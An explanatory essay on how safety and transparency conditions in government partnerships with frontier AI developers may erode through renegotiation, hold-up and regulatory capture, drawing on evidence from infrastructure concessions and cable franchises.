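# Renegotiation and capture risks in government partnerships with frontier AI developers

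## What do governments and AI developers agree to, and why might the terms not last?

A handful of private companies, known as frontier AI developers or labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments now buy these models, test them and build public services on them. An AI partnership is any agreement, binding or not, by which a government buys, tests, hosts or promotes a developer's models. Many partnerships come with conditions. A safety condition limits what users may do with a model or how the model may behave, or requires tests and safeguards. A transparency condition requires disclosure, to the state or the public, of contracts, tests, incidents or changes to the model.

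Most of the large partnerships date from 2025 and 2026, so there has been little time to see whether their conditions last. But governments have relied on private partners to build and run infrastructure, such as roads and water systems, for more than four decades. Lux (2026), in *Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, calls the results mixed. Some firms delivered roads and tunnels that the state could not have built as efficiently alone, while others renegotiated their contracts almost as soon as the financing closed.

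### Concessions, hold-up and capture

A concession is a long contract under which a private firm builds or runs public infrastructure and is paid by users or the state. For example, a firm might build a motorway, collect tolls for thirty years and then hand the road over to the government. Concessions are attractive because, as Lux explains, a firm that must maintain a road for thirty years has a reason to build it well. But this only works if the government can specify, measure and enforce the quality it wants.

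No contract of that length can specify what happens in every future circumstance. A contract that leaves some out is called incomplete, and nearly all contracts are, though some leave out much more than others. For example, parents might hire a childminder for the school year and agree on afternoons and a weekly rate. If a burst pipe then closes the school for three weeks, the contract doesn't specify who looks after the children in the morning or what it costs.

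Renegotiation, in the strict sense, is a change to the substance of a signed agreement that the agreement did not provide for. If a lease raises the rent with inflation every January, the January increase is not a renegotiation, because the lease already provides for it. But if the landlord asks for more in June and the tenant gives in, they have renegotiated. Much renegotiation is sensible, but it is opportunistic when one side exploits the other's dependence for gain rather than responding to an unforeseen event.

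From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a project failed through bad luck or because bidders submitted forecasts they didn't quite believe and expected the state to step in. Lux cites the toll roads around Madrid, where traffic on two routes reached only 16% of the forecast, several operators became insolvent and the state ended up with a bailout of more than €5 billion. Either cause could have led to the same bailout.

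Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made investments that it would lose by leaving. For example, a builder might tear out a homeowner's old kitchen and then demand another few thousand to fit the new one. The homeowner could hire someone else, but would lose the deposit and spend weeks without a sink. The money, time and lost performance involved in replacing a supplier are called the switching cost, which roughly limits how much extra the supplier can demand.

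Capture occurs when a public body comes to put the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. This can happen even without bribes. For example, a food inspector who visits the same restaurant chain every month, likes its managers and hopes to work there one day may begin to overlook minor violations.

### Four kinds of AI partnership

In a purchase agreement, the government pays, the developer supplies access to its models, and the signed terms bind both. The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. Under a 27-month agreement with OpenAI due to start on 1 October 2026, GSA offers agencies a 50% discount on usage of ChatGPT models, with no minimum order. An earlier deal, announced in August 2025, offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025).

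The price in such a deal is firm, but the agency has a harder time adding its own conditions. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains why in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). Federal agencies most often buy AI models as ordinary commercial software, under rules that limit them to roughly the terms other customers get. The developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, therefore applies by default. Agencies can negotiate their own terms on transparency and governance through another route, but they often avoid it for AI because it takes too long.

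A military prototype agreement pays a developer to build something for the armed forces to try. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon used "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. These agreements are binding but have no standard clauses to fall back on, so "the guardrails are whatever the parties negotiate" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The usual statutory process for contract disputes doesn't apply either, though the parties can write in something similar. OpenAI's prototype agreement has already run past its first end date, and HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, lists an extension from June 2026 to June 2027.

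Under pre-release testing agreements, which are voluntary, developers give government evaluators a model before the public can use it, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The evaluators look for national security risks and report their findings to the developer. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

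The last and most varied kind of agreement includes memoranda of understanding and national infrastructure deals. The developer typically offers training, advice or a possible role in building data centres. The government offers its endorsement, access to officials and sometimes a route to sites and permits. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, commits the two sides to "collaborate", "identify" and "explore", and closes by describing itself as "voluntary, not legally binding". A newer memorandum, which OpenAI and Chile's science ministry announced on 17 November 2026, includes no commitment to invest or purchase, and the two sides will settle later what each provides. Other deals go further, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, contrasts Chile's memorandum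 with four deals between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi that same month, which cover permits and investments.

Some agreements fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore, for example, is partly a testing agreement because it includes technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models, as Koh (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Across the four kinds, ordinary purchases bind firmly, but mostly on price and access, while the agreements that deal most directly with safety tend to be voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Pentagon's agreements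 are the main exception, because the two sides fought over safety terms in a binding contract.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about these partnerships comes down to five claims:

1. The agreements are incomplete.
2. The state comes to depend on the supplier.
3. Dependence lets one side reopen the terms.
4. Safety and transparency conditions are the easiest terms to give up.
5. The public bodies whose job is to defend those conditions can be captured.

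If all five premises hold, the conditions a government announces when it signs an agreement are a poor guide to the ones in force a few years later. But some of the premises are less certain than others, and someone could accept the first two and still reject the conclusion.

The premise that these agreements are incomplete is the easiest to accept, because the product and its uses change during the life of the agreement. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements have flexibility built in for this reason. The safety terms can also have gaps. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the filters and monitoring around its model. As Tillipman points out in Washington Technology, which provision prevails when a filter blocks a lawful use depends on contract language that neither side has made public. The economic theory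 of why parties knowingly sign incomplete contracts bears on this premise, as do the published fragments of the Pentagon's agreements.

Governments' dependence on AI developers is less certain, and the evidence for it is strongest in the military. Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified networks, and Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to rely on it so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues more generally that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what a military can decide in practice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that countries that import their models include the risk of losing access in national risk registers and procurement terms.

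Civilian purchases have different terms. An agency can stop buying whenever it likes, because there is no minimum order and several developers compete. If it is still stuck with one model, the reason must be the software and habits its staff have built around that model, not the contract. The relevant evidence is therefore what it has cost governments to replace a model, along with the position of states that have no frontier developer of their own.

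The infrastructure record should help most in judging whether dependence leads to reopened terms, since it covers how often states and operators have changed concessions after signing, how soon, and who benefited. The comparison is weaker on contract length, because a road concession can run for thirty years, whereas the federal AI deals run for two or three at most. A developer that wants a better price may not need to reopen the contract, because it can wait for it to expire. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes an already-extended deal that was nearing its end in October 2026 when the new one arrived. Changing terms at renewal isn't strictly renegotiation, but it leaves a buyer who can't leave in much the same position.

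Safety and transparency would be given up first partly because they are hard to measure. "The private partner optimizes toward whatever the contract actually measures and enforces," Lux writes. He contrasts highways, where anyone can check whether a lane is open, with hospitals, where the quality of treatment is much harder to measure. A model's safety seems closer to the quality of hospital treatment. Another reason is that the official who wants the system running by spring takes part in the negotiations, while most of the people who would bear the harm do not. Transparency may be missing from the start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it on 10 September.

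At least one case seems to count against this premise. In March 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon reopened their days-old agreement after a public backlash and added language against domestic surveillance. Tillipman questions how much the new wording prohibits, but the change was at least meant to tighten the terms. Testing the premise more fully requires looking at what happened to safety and disclosure duties in infrastructure when the state could not easily replace the operator, and at how much of the AI agreements the public can see.

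Capture has the least direct evidence so far. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises the suspicion that regulators who depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that capture has happened. CAISI's set-up gives a more concrete reason to look closely, because it both evaluates developers' models and serves as the industry's primary point of contact in the US government. However, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, which a captured body might not have done. In judging capture, how the testing bodies have behaved under pressure matters more than how they are organised.

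### The state can reopen the terms too

Either the company or the government may seek to renegotiate, and the argument does not assume that it is always the company. Renegotiation is firm-led when the private operator asks for it and government-led when the state does. Several of the clearest AI cases so far are government-led.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its contracts for AI services within 180 days, in effect removing developers' own restrictions. Anthropic, which already had agreements with the department, would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the designation "suggests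 an attempt to rewrite the terms" on which frontier developers may do business with the government. Testing agreements have changed more quietly. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which dated from August 2024, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

A government has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Under ordinary federal contracts, it can terminate for its own convenience or order changes, and the contractor usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. It can also shut a firm out of other business. Depending on a developer therefore may not weaken a government's bargaining position. A state that badly needs a model may pay more for it or accept the developer's restrictions, as hold-up theory predicts. Or it may decide that something so important cannot remain subject to a private company's veto. The Cairo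 Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the second response, arguing that once a model becomes strategically indispensable, "the state's answer is likely to harden".

Sometimes both sides try to change the same terms. After the Hegseth memo, GSA drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases and bar AI systems from refusing work because of a contractor's discretionary policies. Industry groups objected during the public comment period. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the AI purchasing language due to take effect on 19 October 2026 included some of the changes they had requested.

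## Why do parties sign a contract and then reopen it?

When a government chooses an AI developer, it usually has several to pick from. Two years later, its staff may have built so much around the chosen developer's model that the others are no longer realistic alternatives. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson describes how "a large numbers bidding competition at the outset" can turn into a deal between very few parties, both while the contract runs and when it comes up for renewal.

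Parties reopen contracts because one or both sides make investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, list the usual forms, including a plant next door to its only customer, equipment made to one buyer's design, and skills useful with only one partner. Some of these investments are obvious at signing, while others build up slowly, such as what people learn by doing the job.

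An incomplete contract can't fully protect these investments, but Williamson expects most people to keep their promises most of the time. The danger comes when an unforeseen event falls outside the agreement and a lot is at stake.

### Oakland's cable television contract

In 1968, the economist Harold Demsetz asked why governments regulate the prices of monopolies such as electricity companies. He argued that even if only one firm can sensibly serve a town, many can compete for the right to do so, and the town can choose the one that offers the lowest price. The legal scholar Richard Posner wanted cities to award cable television franchises this way. Williamson was much more sceptical in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), which used Oakland, California, as its main example.

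*Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* (Littlechild, 2001) describes how Oakland invited bids in 1970 to build and run a cable system under a 15-year contract. The city wanted a basic service, System A, and a fuller one, System B, with special programming. It awarded the contract based on the price of System A alone. The contents of System B were left open, and the operator would set its price later with the city council's approval. The winning bid was half the next lowest and a third of the one after that.

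More than 90% of subscribers took both systems, at three and a half times the price of System A, so the city had in effect auctioned a product that hardly anyone bought by itself. The operator then renegotiated, winning later deadlines, lower damages, higher rates and permission to delay some of what it had promised. The contract required service to meet the industry's "highest and best accepted standards", but the city's staff couldn't judge whether it did and had to arrange for a consultant to test it.

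Oakland had a right to terminate the contract if the operator missed its deadlines, but it was unwilling to take over the system. The experienced staff worked for the operator, the contract had no clear rules for valuing the plant, and a takeover would have meant lawsuits and delay. According to Crocker and Masten, that left the city with a choice between regulating the operator and putting up with a monopoly.

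Williamson recognised that one city might not be typical, and later research was more favourable to cable operators. Crocker and Masten review several studies by Robin Prager and Mark Zupan. Prager found no sign in 92 Massachusetts communities that winning bidders systematically broke their promises. In her wider survey, though, more than 20% of communities reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or mediocre service. Zupan surveyed 66 cable systems and found that operators seldom reneged, and that those who asked to renegotiate mostly did so because of unforeseen circumstances. He attributed this to reputation, penalty clauses and the cities' own bargaining power.

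Less comfortingly, Zupan reports that only 7 of 3,516 communities failed to renew with their existing operator. Some communities were no doubt satisfied, but a rate that low suggests rivals had little chance at renewal. Almost all cities seem to have depended on their operators, though operators exploited this only some of the time.

Littlechild's own case went better still. In 1998, London Underground signed a 30-year contract for a private consortium to run and renew its electricity network. The competing bids were within a few percent of each other, and the contract defined quality precisely. The Underground kept ownership of the existing network and kept 30 of its own staff to monitor the work. After two and a half years neither side had renegotiated, though that is early in a 30-year contract. Unlike Oakland, the Underground also had the advantage of buying a mature technology, and its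 advisers expected no major innovations. Frontier AI looks much less mature, more like cable television in 1970.

### Bidding low and asking for more later

Williamson suspected that the winning bidder in Oakland had bid low just to secure the contract. García Morales (2010), in *Opportunistic Renegotiation of Infrastructure Concessions as Rent Seeking*, argues that when firms expect to renegotiate, they bid to win the auction, their bids have little to do with what they intend to deliver, and the state may choose the firm that is best at renegotiating.

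Suppose one firm needs 100 to run a service and bids 100. A less efficient firm needs 110 but is confident of getting another 20 after signing, so it can bid 90 and win. The state expects to save 10 but ends up paying 110, which is 10 more than the first firm bid.

Competition between bidders can offset some of the loss from renegotiation. If every bidder expects to gain 20 by renegotiating later, they will all bid 20 less, and the state gets in advance what it is going to lose. But this works only if the state's later concession is money. If an agency gets a lower price in the first year and then waives a duty to report incidents, it has saved some money, but the people the duty protected may have got nothing in return.

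OpenAI's $1 deal for federal agencies, since replaced by a smaller discount, looks like a low bid made with a plan to renegotiate, but the price alone isn't enough to tell. Software companies often give a product away to win users without any plan to rewrite the terms.

### When the state can't or won't enforce the terms

The state cannot always hold a firm to the contract it signed. In 1985, the cable operator in Santa Ana, California, asked for an immediate 60% rate increase. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana Officials Believe Cable Pact Will Protect Consumer*, the city manager said that the company had overrun its costs and that refusing to negotiate would mean a lengthy court battle. The city negotiated and got a rate freeze until July, but federal law was about to take away much of its control over rates anyway.

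Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002), in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, built a formal model of this problem. It has four steps:

1. The state offers a contract, and the firm decides whether to accept before it knows if its costs will be low or high.
2. The firm accepts if the contract is worth it on average, so a profit when costs are low has to make up for a loss when they are high.
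3. The firm learns its costs. If they are low, it carries on. If they are high, it faces a loss and tries to renegotiate.
4. The state manages to enforce the original contract with some probability, which rises with the amount it spends on enforcement. If it fails, the two sides bargain.

Let ν be the probability that costs turn out low, and π(x) the probability that the state enforces the contract after spending x on enforcement. Then:

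Pr(renegotiation) = (1 − ν) × (1 − π(x))

For example, if 40% of firms turn out to have high costs and the state can enforce the contract 70% of the time, the probability of renegotiation is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Even an honest firm may ask to renegotiate, because it took a fair gamble, lost, and now wants the state to cover the loss.

When the firm and the state renegotiate, each side gets worse terms the more it would lose if the talks failed. The firm would lose the investment it has already sunk, and the state would lose the service. A military that runs operations on a model would probably lose a lot, while a developer that sells the same model to millions of other customers may have sunk rather little in that one contract.

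Beyond some point, more enforcement costs the state more than it saves, so even a competent government will tolerate some renegotiation. It will tolerate more if it gives extra weight to the firm's interests, which is how the model represents capture. Better courts and less corruption make renegotiation rarer, but formal arbitration can make it more common because it makes reopening the contract cheaper.

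The model covers output, costs and payments but not safety. But a firm that is losing money could also recover by dropping an expensive duty. This may be easier than raising the price if the state can't readily tell whether the firm is performing the duty.

### When the firm is the one that can't leave

A company can't move a copper mine once it has dug it, so the host government can often ask for better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and his theory became known as the obsolescing bargain. According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), the first deal favours the foreign company, but bargaining power shifts to the host government once the company has invested and its assets can be held hostage.

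*Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) gives several examples. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the regional government cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election. In Limeira, also in Brazil, the water operator didn't get the automatic tariff adjustments in its contract, and the mayor argued that a previous administration had signed an unfair deal. In Tucumán, Argentina, a new local government took office in 1995 and tried to limit the water tariff increases its predecessor had agreed to. The water company left the following year.

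In one model of renegotiation, the government that signs the contract keeps its word, and the risk is that the next government will reopen it. The timing of CAISI's renegotiated testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI fits this model, though it is less clear that the government was exploiting investments the companies could not recover.

Investors who expect a government to break its promises charge for that risk in advance, so users pay for the government's reputation even if it keeps them. Guasch and colleagues cite estimates from the background literature of their 2002 paper that the risk adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, and they calculate that an extra 5 points raises tariffs by about 20%.

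Vernon's theory doesn't hold everywhere. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* used data on 563 subsidiaries of American firms in 49 countries. It reports strong evidence that the bargain obsolesces in mining and other extractive industries, but no such built-in tendency in manufacturing. Governments can squeeze a firm in less extreme ways than nationalising it, as the Latin American governments did with tariffs. The theory could therefore still hold even though, as Andersson points out, governments almost stopped nationalising foreign firms after the mid-1970s. In *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, Ramamurti (2001) argues that agreements between the firm's home government and the host government now shape what the host can demand.

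A government has less leverage over the developer of a trained AI model than over the owner of a mine, because the developer can sell the model elsewhere. A data centre is much more like a mine. But sunk assets are only one source of bargaining power. According to Eden and Molot (2002), the outcome in Vernon's framework depends on each side's resources, how much it cares about the issue, how constrained it is and how much it can coerce the other. The US government, for example, can threaten a developer's other business whether or not the developer has built anything for the government.

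### Telling adaptation from opportunism

Both sides can also have good reasons to reopen a contract. If the childminder in the earlier example agrees to work more hours for more pay while the school is closed, she and the parents are better off. But if she waits until the parents have a flight to catch and then asks for triple the pay, she is exploiting the fact that they can't find anyone else in time.

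Guasch and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2002 model, between renegotiations that leave at least one side better off and neither worse off, and those that only shift money from one side to the other. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. García Morales gives three reasons why a firm might want to renegotiate: it misjudged the costs of working in a new setting, an outside event such as a natural disaster hit it, or it saw that the state was weak and took advantage. A firm with the third reason will claim one of the other two, and governments can hide their opportunism in the same way.

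The stated reason is therefore poor evidence. A more useful test is whether the other side would have agreed if it could have left without losing anything. Many cases will be mixed, since a real surprise can prompt the renegotiation while one side's dependence on the other determines who ends up worse off. For example, a new model might make an agency's old safety tests useless. Replacing them with better ones is adaptation, but dropping them because the developer won't otherwise deliver the new model is hold-up, even though the tests were out of date.

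Frequent renegotiation isn't necessarily a bad sign. Beuve and Saussier (2021), in *Renegotiations and Renewals of Public Contracts*, studied French car park contracts and found that a moderate amount of renegotiation made a public authority more likely to renew with the same partner, but only where the authority had discretion over whom to choose. They interpret this as a sign that the partners could adapt their contracts over time. That seems plausible, although an authority with discretion might also renew because the relationship has become too comfortable.

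Parties can plan for surprises by agreeing on a procedure for changes. If London Underground wanted extra work, its contract required the contractor to show that its price was the lowest reasonable one over the life of the equipment. For one such change, the firm expecting the work had to plot its prices on its last 20 jobs to show that it wasn't charging more than usual. Changes like these aren't renegotiation in the strict sense, because the contract provided for them.

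The other common solution is a shorter contract, which leaves less time for surprises. But as Crocker and Masten explain, the buyer then has to bargain more often with a supplier it may not be able to leave. The short federal AI deals have this problem.

### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical example, an agency pays a developer 10 a year under a contract with three years left. A rival offers an equally good model at the same price, but switching would cost the agency 30. Leaving would cost 3 × 10 + 30 = 60 over the three years. Staying is cheaper as long as the price is below 20 a year, so the developer can ask for up to 20. This assumes the agency can't get the old terms enforced and believes the developer would walk away if refused.

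In this example, the contract also includes a safety duty, such as regular independent tests. The duty costs the supplier 4 a year and is worth 6 to the public, so it is worth keeping. But the official who manages the contract values it at only 2, perhaps because superiors notice a late system sooner than a missing test.

| Situation | What happens | Public's loss per year | What drives the result |
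|---|---|---|---|
| Agency can leave freely, official values the duty at 2 | Supplier buys a waiver for 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | The official's low valuation |
| Agency is dependent, price is fixed, official values the duty at 2 | Supplier gets a waiver for nothing | 6 | Switching cost, which removes the compensation |
| Agency is dependent, price can rise, official values the duty at 6 | Duty stays, price rises to as much as 20 | Up to 10, all in money | Switching cost |
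| Agency is dependent, price is fixed, official values the duty at 6 | Supplier gets a waiver for nothing | 6 | Switching cost combined with a fixed price |
| Official wants the duty gone | Both sides agree to drop it | 6 | The official's aims |

If the agency can leave freely, the supplier has to pay for a waiver of the duty. It will offer up to 4 a year, and the official will accept anything over 2. At a price cut of 3, each of them counts a gain of 1, while the public saves 3 and loses protection worth 6. So the duty can disappear even when neither side depends on the other. If the official valued the protection at 6, as the public does, the supplier could not offer enough.

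When the agency depends on the supplier, the supplier can demand the waiver without offering anything in return. The official could refuse and switch suppliers, but that would mean spending 30 to keep a duty the official values at 6 over three years. The official would waive the duty even without dependence, but the agency would then get something in return. If the supplier can also raise the price, it will do both. The official will accept a loss of up to 10 a year before leaving, so the supplier takes the waiver, which the official counts as a loss of 2, and raises the price by 8. Together these are worth 12 to the supplier, compared with 10 from a price rise alone.

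If the official instead cares about the duty as much as the public does, dependence raises the price but doesn't reduce safety. A supplier that can raise its price does best to leave the duty alone and take the full 10 in money. If it insisted on a waiver, it could raise the price by only 4 and save another 4, for a total of 8.

A fixed price can reverse that. If the agency can enforce the price but not the duty, the supplier can't get more money, so its next best option is a waiver of the duty. Even a conscientious official would grant it, because losing the duty costs 18 over three years, less than the 30 it would cost to switch suppliers. In AI purchases where the price is the firmest term, fixing it may therefore shift the supplier's demands to terms that are harder to check.

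In the last case, the official sees the duty as an obstacle and would pay 3 a year to be rid of it. The supplier saves 4 by dropping it, so it agrees when the official asks. Neither side has to threaten the other, and they would drop the duty whether switching costs 30 or nothing. More competing suppliers wouldn't protect it either.

A supplier might still refuse if it wants the duty for its own reasons. Suppose dropping the duty would cost the supplier 5 a year overall, because other customers would trust it less. The official's 3 isn't enough to change its mind, so the state would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 5 a year. A ban on other government business could easily cost it that much. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to this case than to ordinary hold-up by a supplier.

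## How often are infrastructure concessions renegotiated, and who gains?

Most of the evidence comes from Latin America, where governments handed hundreds of roads, ports and water systems to private operators in the 1990s. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, used World Bank data on 942 concessions in 17 countries from the mid-1980s to 2000. His strict definition of renegotiation included significant changes to tariffs, investment plans, service standards and the length of the concession.

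By this definition, operators and governments had renegotiated 281 of the 942 concessions, or 30%. The rate differed enormously between sectors.

| Sector | Concessions | Renegotiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1% |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 10% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74% |

Guasch thinks competition explains much of the difference between electricity and water concessions. If a power company threatens to walk away, the government can often buy electricity from another one, but a city can't easily find a second set of water pipes. That fits the theory of hold-up, and it would suggest that agencies face less hold-up risk when they can choose among several AI developers.

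But the sectors differ in other ways. Governments mostly sold their telecommunications companies outright instead of granting concessions. They awarded about 60% of energy concessions by negotiating with a single firm, which may have left the firm with less to ask for later.

Outside telecommunications, 46% of contracts awarded by competitive bidding were renegotiated, compared with 8% of those negotiated directly. Guasch suspects that firms in direct negotiations got such good terms that they had no reason to reopen them. If so, a low renegotiation rate can be a sign of a bad deal for the government. However, more than three quarters of the direct awards were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway, so the raw gap exaggerates the effect of bidding. After allowing for other factors, Guasch estimates that bidding raises the probability of renegotiation by 10 to 20 percentage points.

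Renegotiation also came early, on average 2.2 years after award, in contracts meant to last 15 to 30 years. The average was 1.6 years in water and 3.1 in transport, perhaps because roads take longer to build. About 85% of the renegotiations happened within four years. Many of the contracts were still young in 2000, so the final share renegotiated must have been higher than 30%.

Operators and governments thus typically reopened a concession at about the age when a federal AI agreement comes up for renewal.

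### What operators and governments got

According to Guasch, operators requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and the two sides jointly requested the rest. Operators usually argued that the contract no longer gave them a fair return. Governments cited new priorities, slow progress or an operator's failure to comply, and their requests often followed the electoral calendar.

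The results mostly favoured the operator:

| Term | Better for the operator | Worse for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Rose in 62% of renegotiations | Fell in 19% |
| Timing of required investment | Later in 69% | Earlier in 18% |
| Amount of required investment | Reduced in 62% | Not reported |
| Costs passed on to users automatically | More of them in 59% | Not reported |
| Annual fee to the government | Changed in the operator's favour in 31% | Changed against it in 17% |
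| Length of the concession | Extended in 38% | Not reported |

Of the terms in this table, required investment is the most like a safety condition. It costs the operator money now, while the public benefits later and may not notice for years if the work is never done. Since tariffs rose in 62% of cases and investment duties shrank in 62%, many operators must have won both, so operators generally didn't have to choose between them.

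Better terms don't necessarily mean high profits, though. Guasch cites preliminary estimates of shareholders' returns in the 1990s. Water investors, whose contracts changed most often, earned about 13% a year, less than the 15.5% needed to justify the risk. Telecommunications investors, whose contracts were hardly ever renegotiated, earned almost 27%, nearly twice what they needed. Some water operators may have bid too low and recovered only part of the loss through renegotiation.

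Users gained less than would be expected from the efficiency figures. In Argentina, regulators assumed that water companies were becoming about 6% more efficient each year, yet tariffs at the largest, Aguas Argentinas, rose by 1.75% a year. The government kept some of the gain through taxes on the service. In a 2001 survey in 17 countries, 63% of people thought privatisation had not been beneficial, up from 43% three years earlier.

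Sometimes the state refused to renegotiate. In 1999, the province of Buenos Aires auctioned a water concession to the highest bidder. Azurix won with a bid of $277 million, while the other three bids were $15 million, $10 million and $8 million. Azurix soon asked to renegotiate, and the province said no. In 2002 the company abandoned the concession, and the province had to run the water system itself.

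Guasch wants governments to refuse renegotiation more often, even if the firm leaves, because firms would then stop making bids they can't honour. But few governments have been willing to risk losing the operator. Of 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001, only 48 ended with the private firm leaving. Guasch suspects governments gave in to keep the operator, though the low number could also mean most projects were going well.

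### A second count gives a different answer about who asked

Guasch and colleagues later examined 307 transport and water concessions from the World Bank data. The concessions were in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, and the researchers knew whether and when each had been renegotiated. The two sides had renegotiated 162 of them, after an average of 3.5 years. Governments led 94 of these renegotiations, firms led 53, and 15 were joint.

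Governments led 58% of the renegotiations in the smaller sample, whereas Guasch's book puts their share at 26%. The two counts must have classified some of the same cases differently. In water, the book's percentages imply about 25 government-led renegotiations across the whole region, but the smaller sample alone contains 59, which a different mix of countries can't explain.

This is partly because it's hard to say who started a renegotiation. Suppose a water company falls behind on its pipes and the mayor asks for a meeting to agree on a new schedule. The mayor made the request, but the company's failure prompted it, and the company may welcome the later deadlines. Guasch and colleagues acknowledge in their 2002 paper that some government-led cases may have begun with an operator's poor performance. The figure of 61% is therefore weak evidence that firms usually reopen contracts, and it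 seems safer to rely on how the contract terms changed than on who requested the renegotiation.

### Regulators, price rules, elections and shocks

The two papers on the 307 concessions also estimate what made renegotiation more likely. Their data have one observation for each year that each concession was running, 1,267 in total. The statistical model relates the chance of renegotiation in a given year to the contract's terms and the country's institutions, economy and elections.

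Governments choose contract terms with the risks in mind, which makes it hard to isolate a term's effect. For example, if they guarantee a minimum income mainly to operators of risky roads, those contracts will break down more often even if the guarantee does no harm. To deal with this, Guasch and colleagues use the share of contracts in other countries that had the same clause at the time. For a water contract signed in Brazil in 1997, the clause's popularity abroad should affect whether Brazil adopted it, but not whether the operator was good at bargaining.

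| Factor | Effect on firm-led renegotiation | Effect on government-led renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator in place at the award | Less likely | Less likely, but the effect is about half as large |
| Price cap | More likely | More likely, by 12 to 15 percentage points |
| National election the year before | More likely, on weak evidence | More likely, by just over 10 points after the first election |
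| Slower economic growth | More likely | More likely, by about 0.5 points a year later for each point of lost growth |
| Minimum income guarantee | More likely | More likely, by 4 to 5 points |
| Entirely private finance | More likely | Less likely, by 12 to 14 points |
| Required investment | More likely | Less likely, by 3 to 6 points |

The directions of the effects in this table are more reliable than their sizes. Governments led 94 renegotiations in roughly 1,267 concession-years, or about 7 per 100. An effect of 12 to 15 points is very large compared with that rate, and the paper advises some caution about the sizes.

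One of the more consistent findings is that concessions with a regulator are renegotiated less often. In Guasch's larger dataset, 17% of concessions with a regulator were renegotiated, against 61% of those without. After allowing for other factors, he estimates that having a regulator lowers the probability of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points. A regulator can check an operator's claim that its costs have risen, and one that exists before the award can also help write a better contract.

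In some versions of the analysis of the 307 concessions, the effect of the regulator weakens once the model corrects for how governments chose the contract terms. Guasch and colleagues suggest this is because much of the benefit of regulators comes from selecting suitable terms. That seems reasonable, though countries that set up regulators early may also have been better at managing contracts generally.

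The need for an independent regulator is less clear. Guasch recommends as much autonomy as possible, but his estimates of its effect were unstable and not always significant. Fewer than 20% of the sectors had an independent regulator, and those that were formally independent may have had little independence in practice.

A price cap limits what an operator can charge, so the operator bears the loss if its costs rise. Under the main alternative, rate-of-return regulation, prices follow costs and users bear more of the risk. In the larger dataset, 42% of price-capped concessions were renegotiated, compared with 13% of those under rate-of-return rules. In the smaller sample, however, 283 of the 307 concessions had price caps, which leaves only 24 for comparison.

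Guasch also found that contracts prescribing how much the operator had to invest were renegotiated 70% of the time, compared with 18% for contracts prescribing results, such as the number of homes with running water. He argues that the two sides can dispute endlessly what counts as an investment. One common dispute was whether it included severance pay for dismissed workers.

About 79% of the government-led renegotiations came between the first and second national elections after the concession began, while the firm-led ones were spread more evenly. Guasch and colleagues interpret this as a sign that governments usually reopen contracts for political reasons. This fits the idea that a new government has less interest in keeping its predecessor's promises.

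I would be more confident in this if the cases weren't so concentrated.

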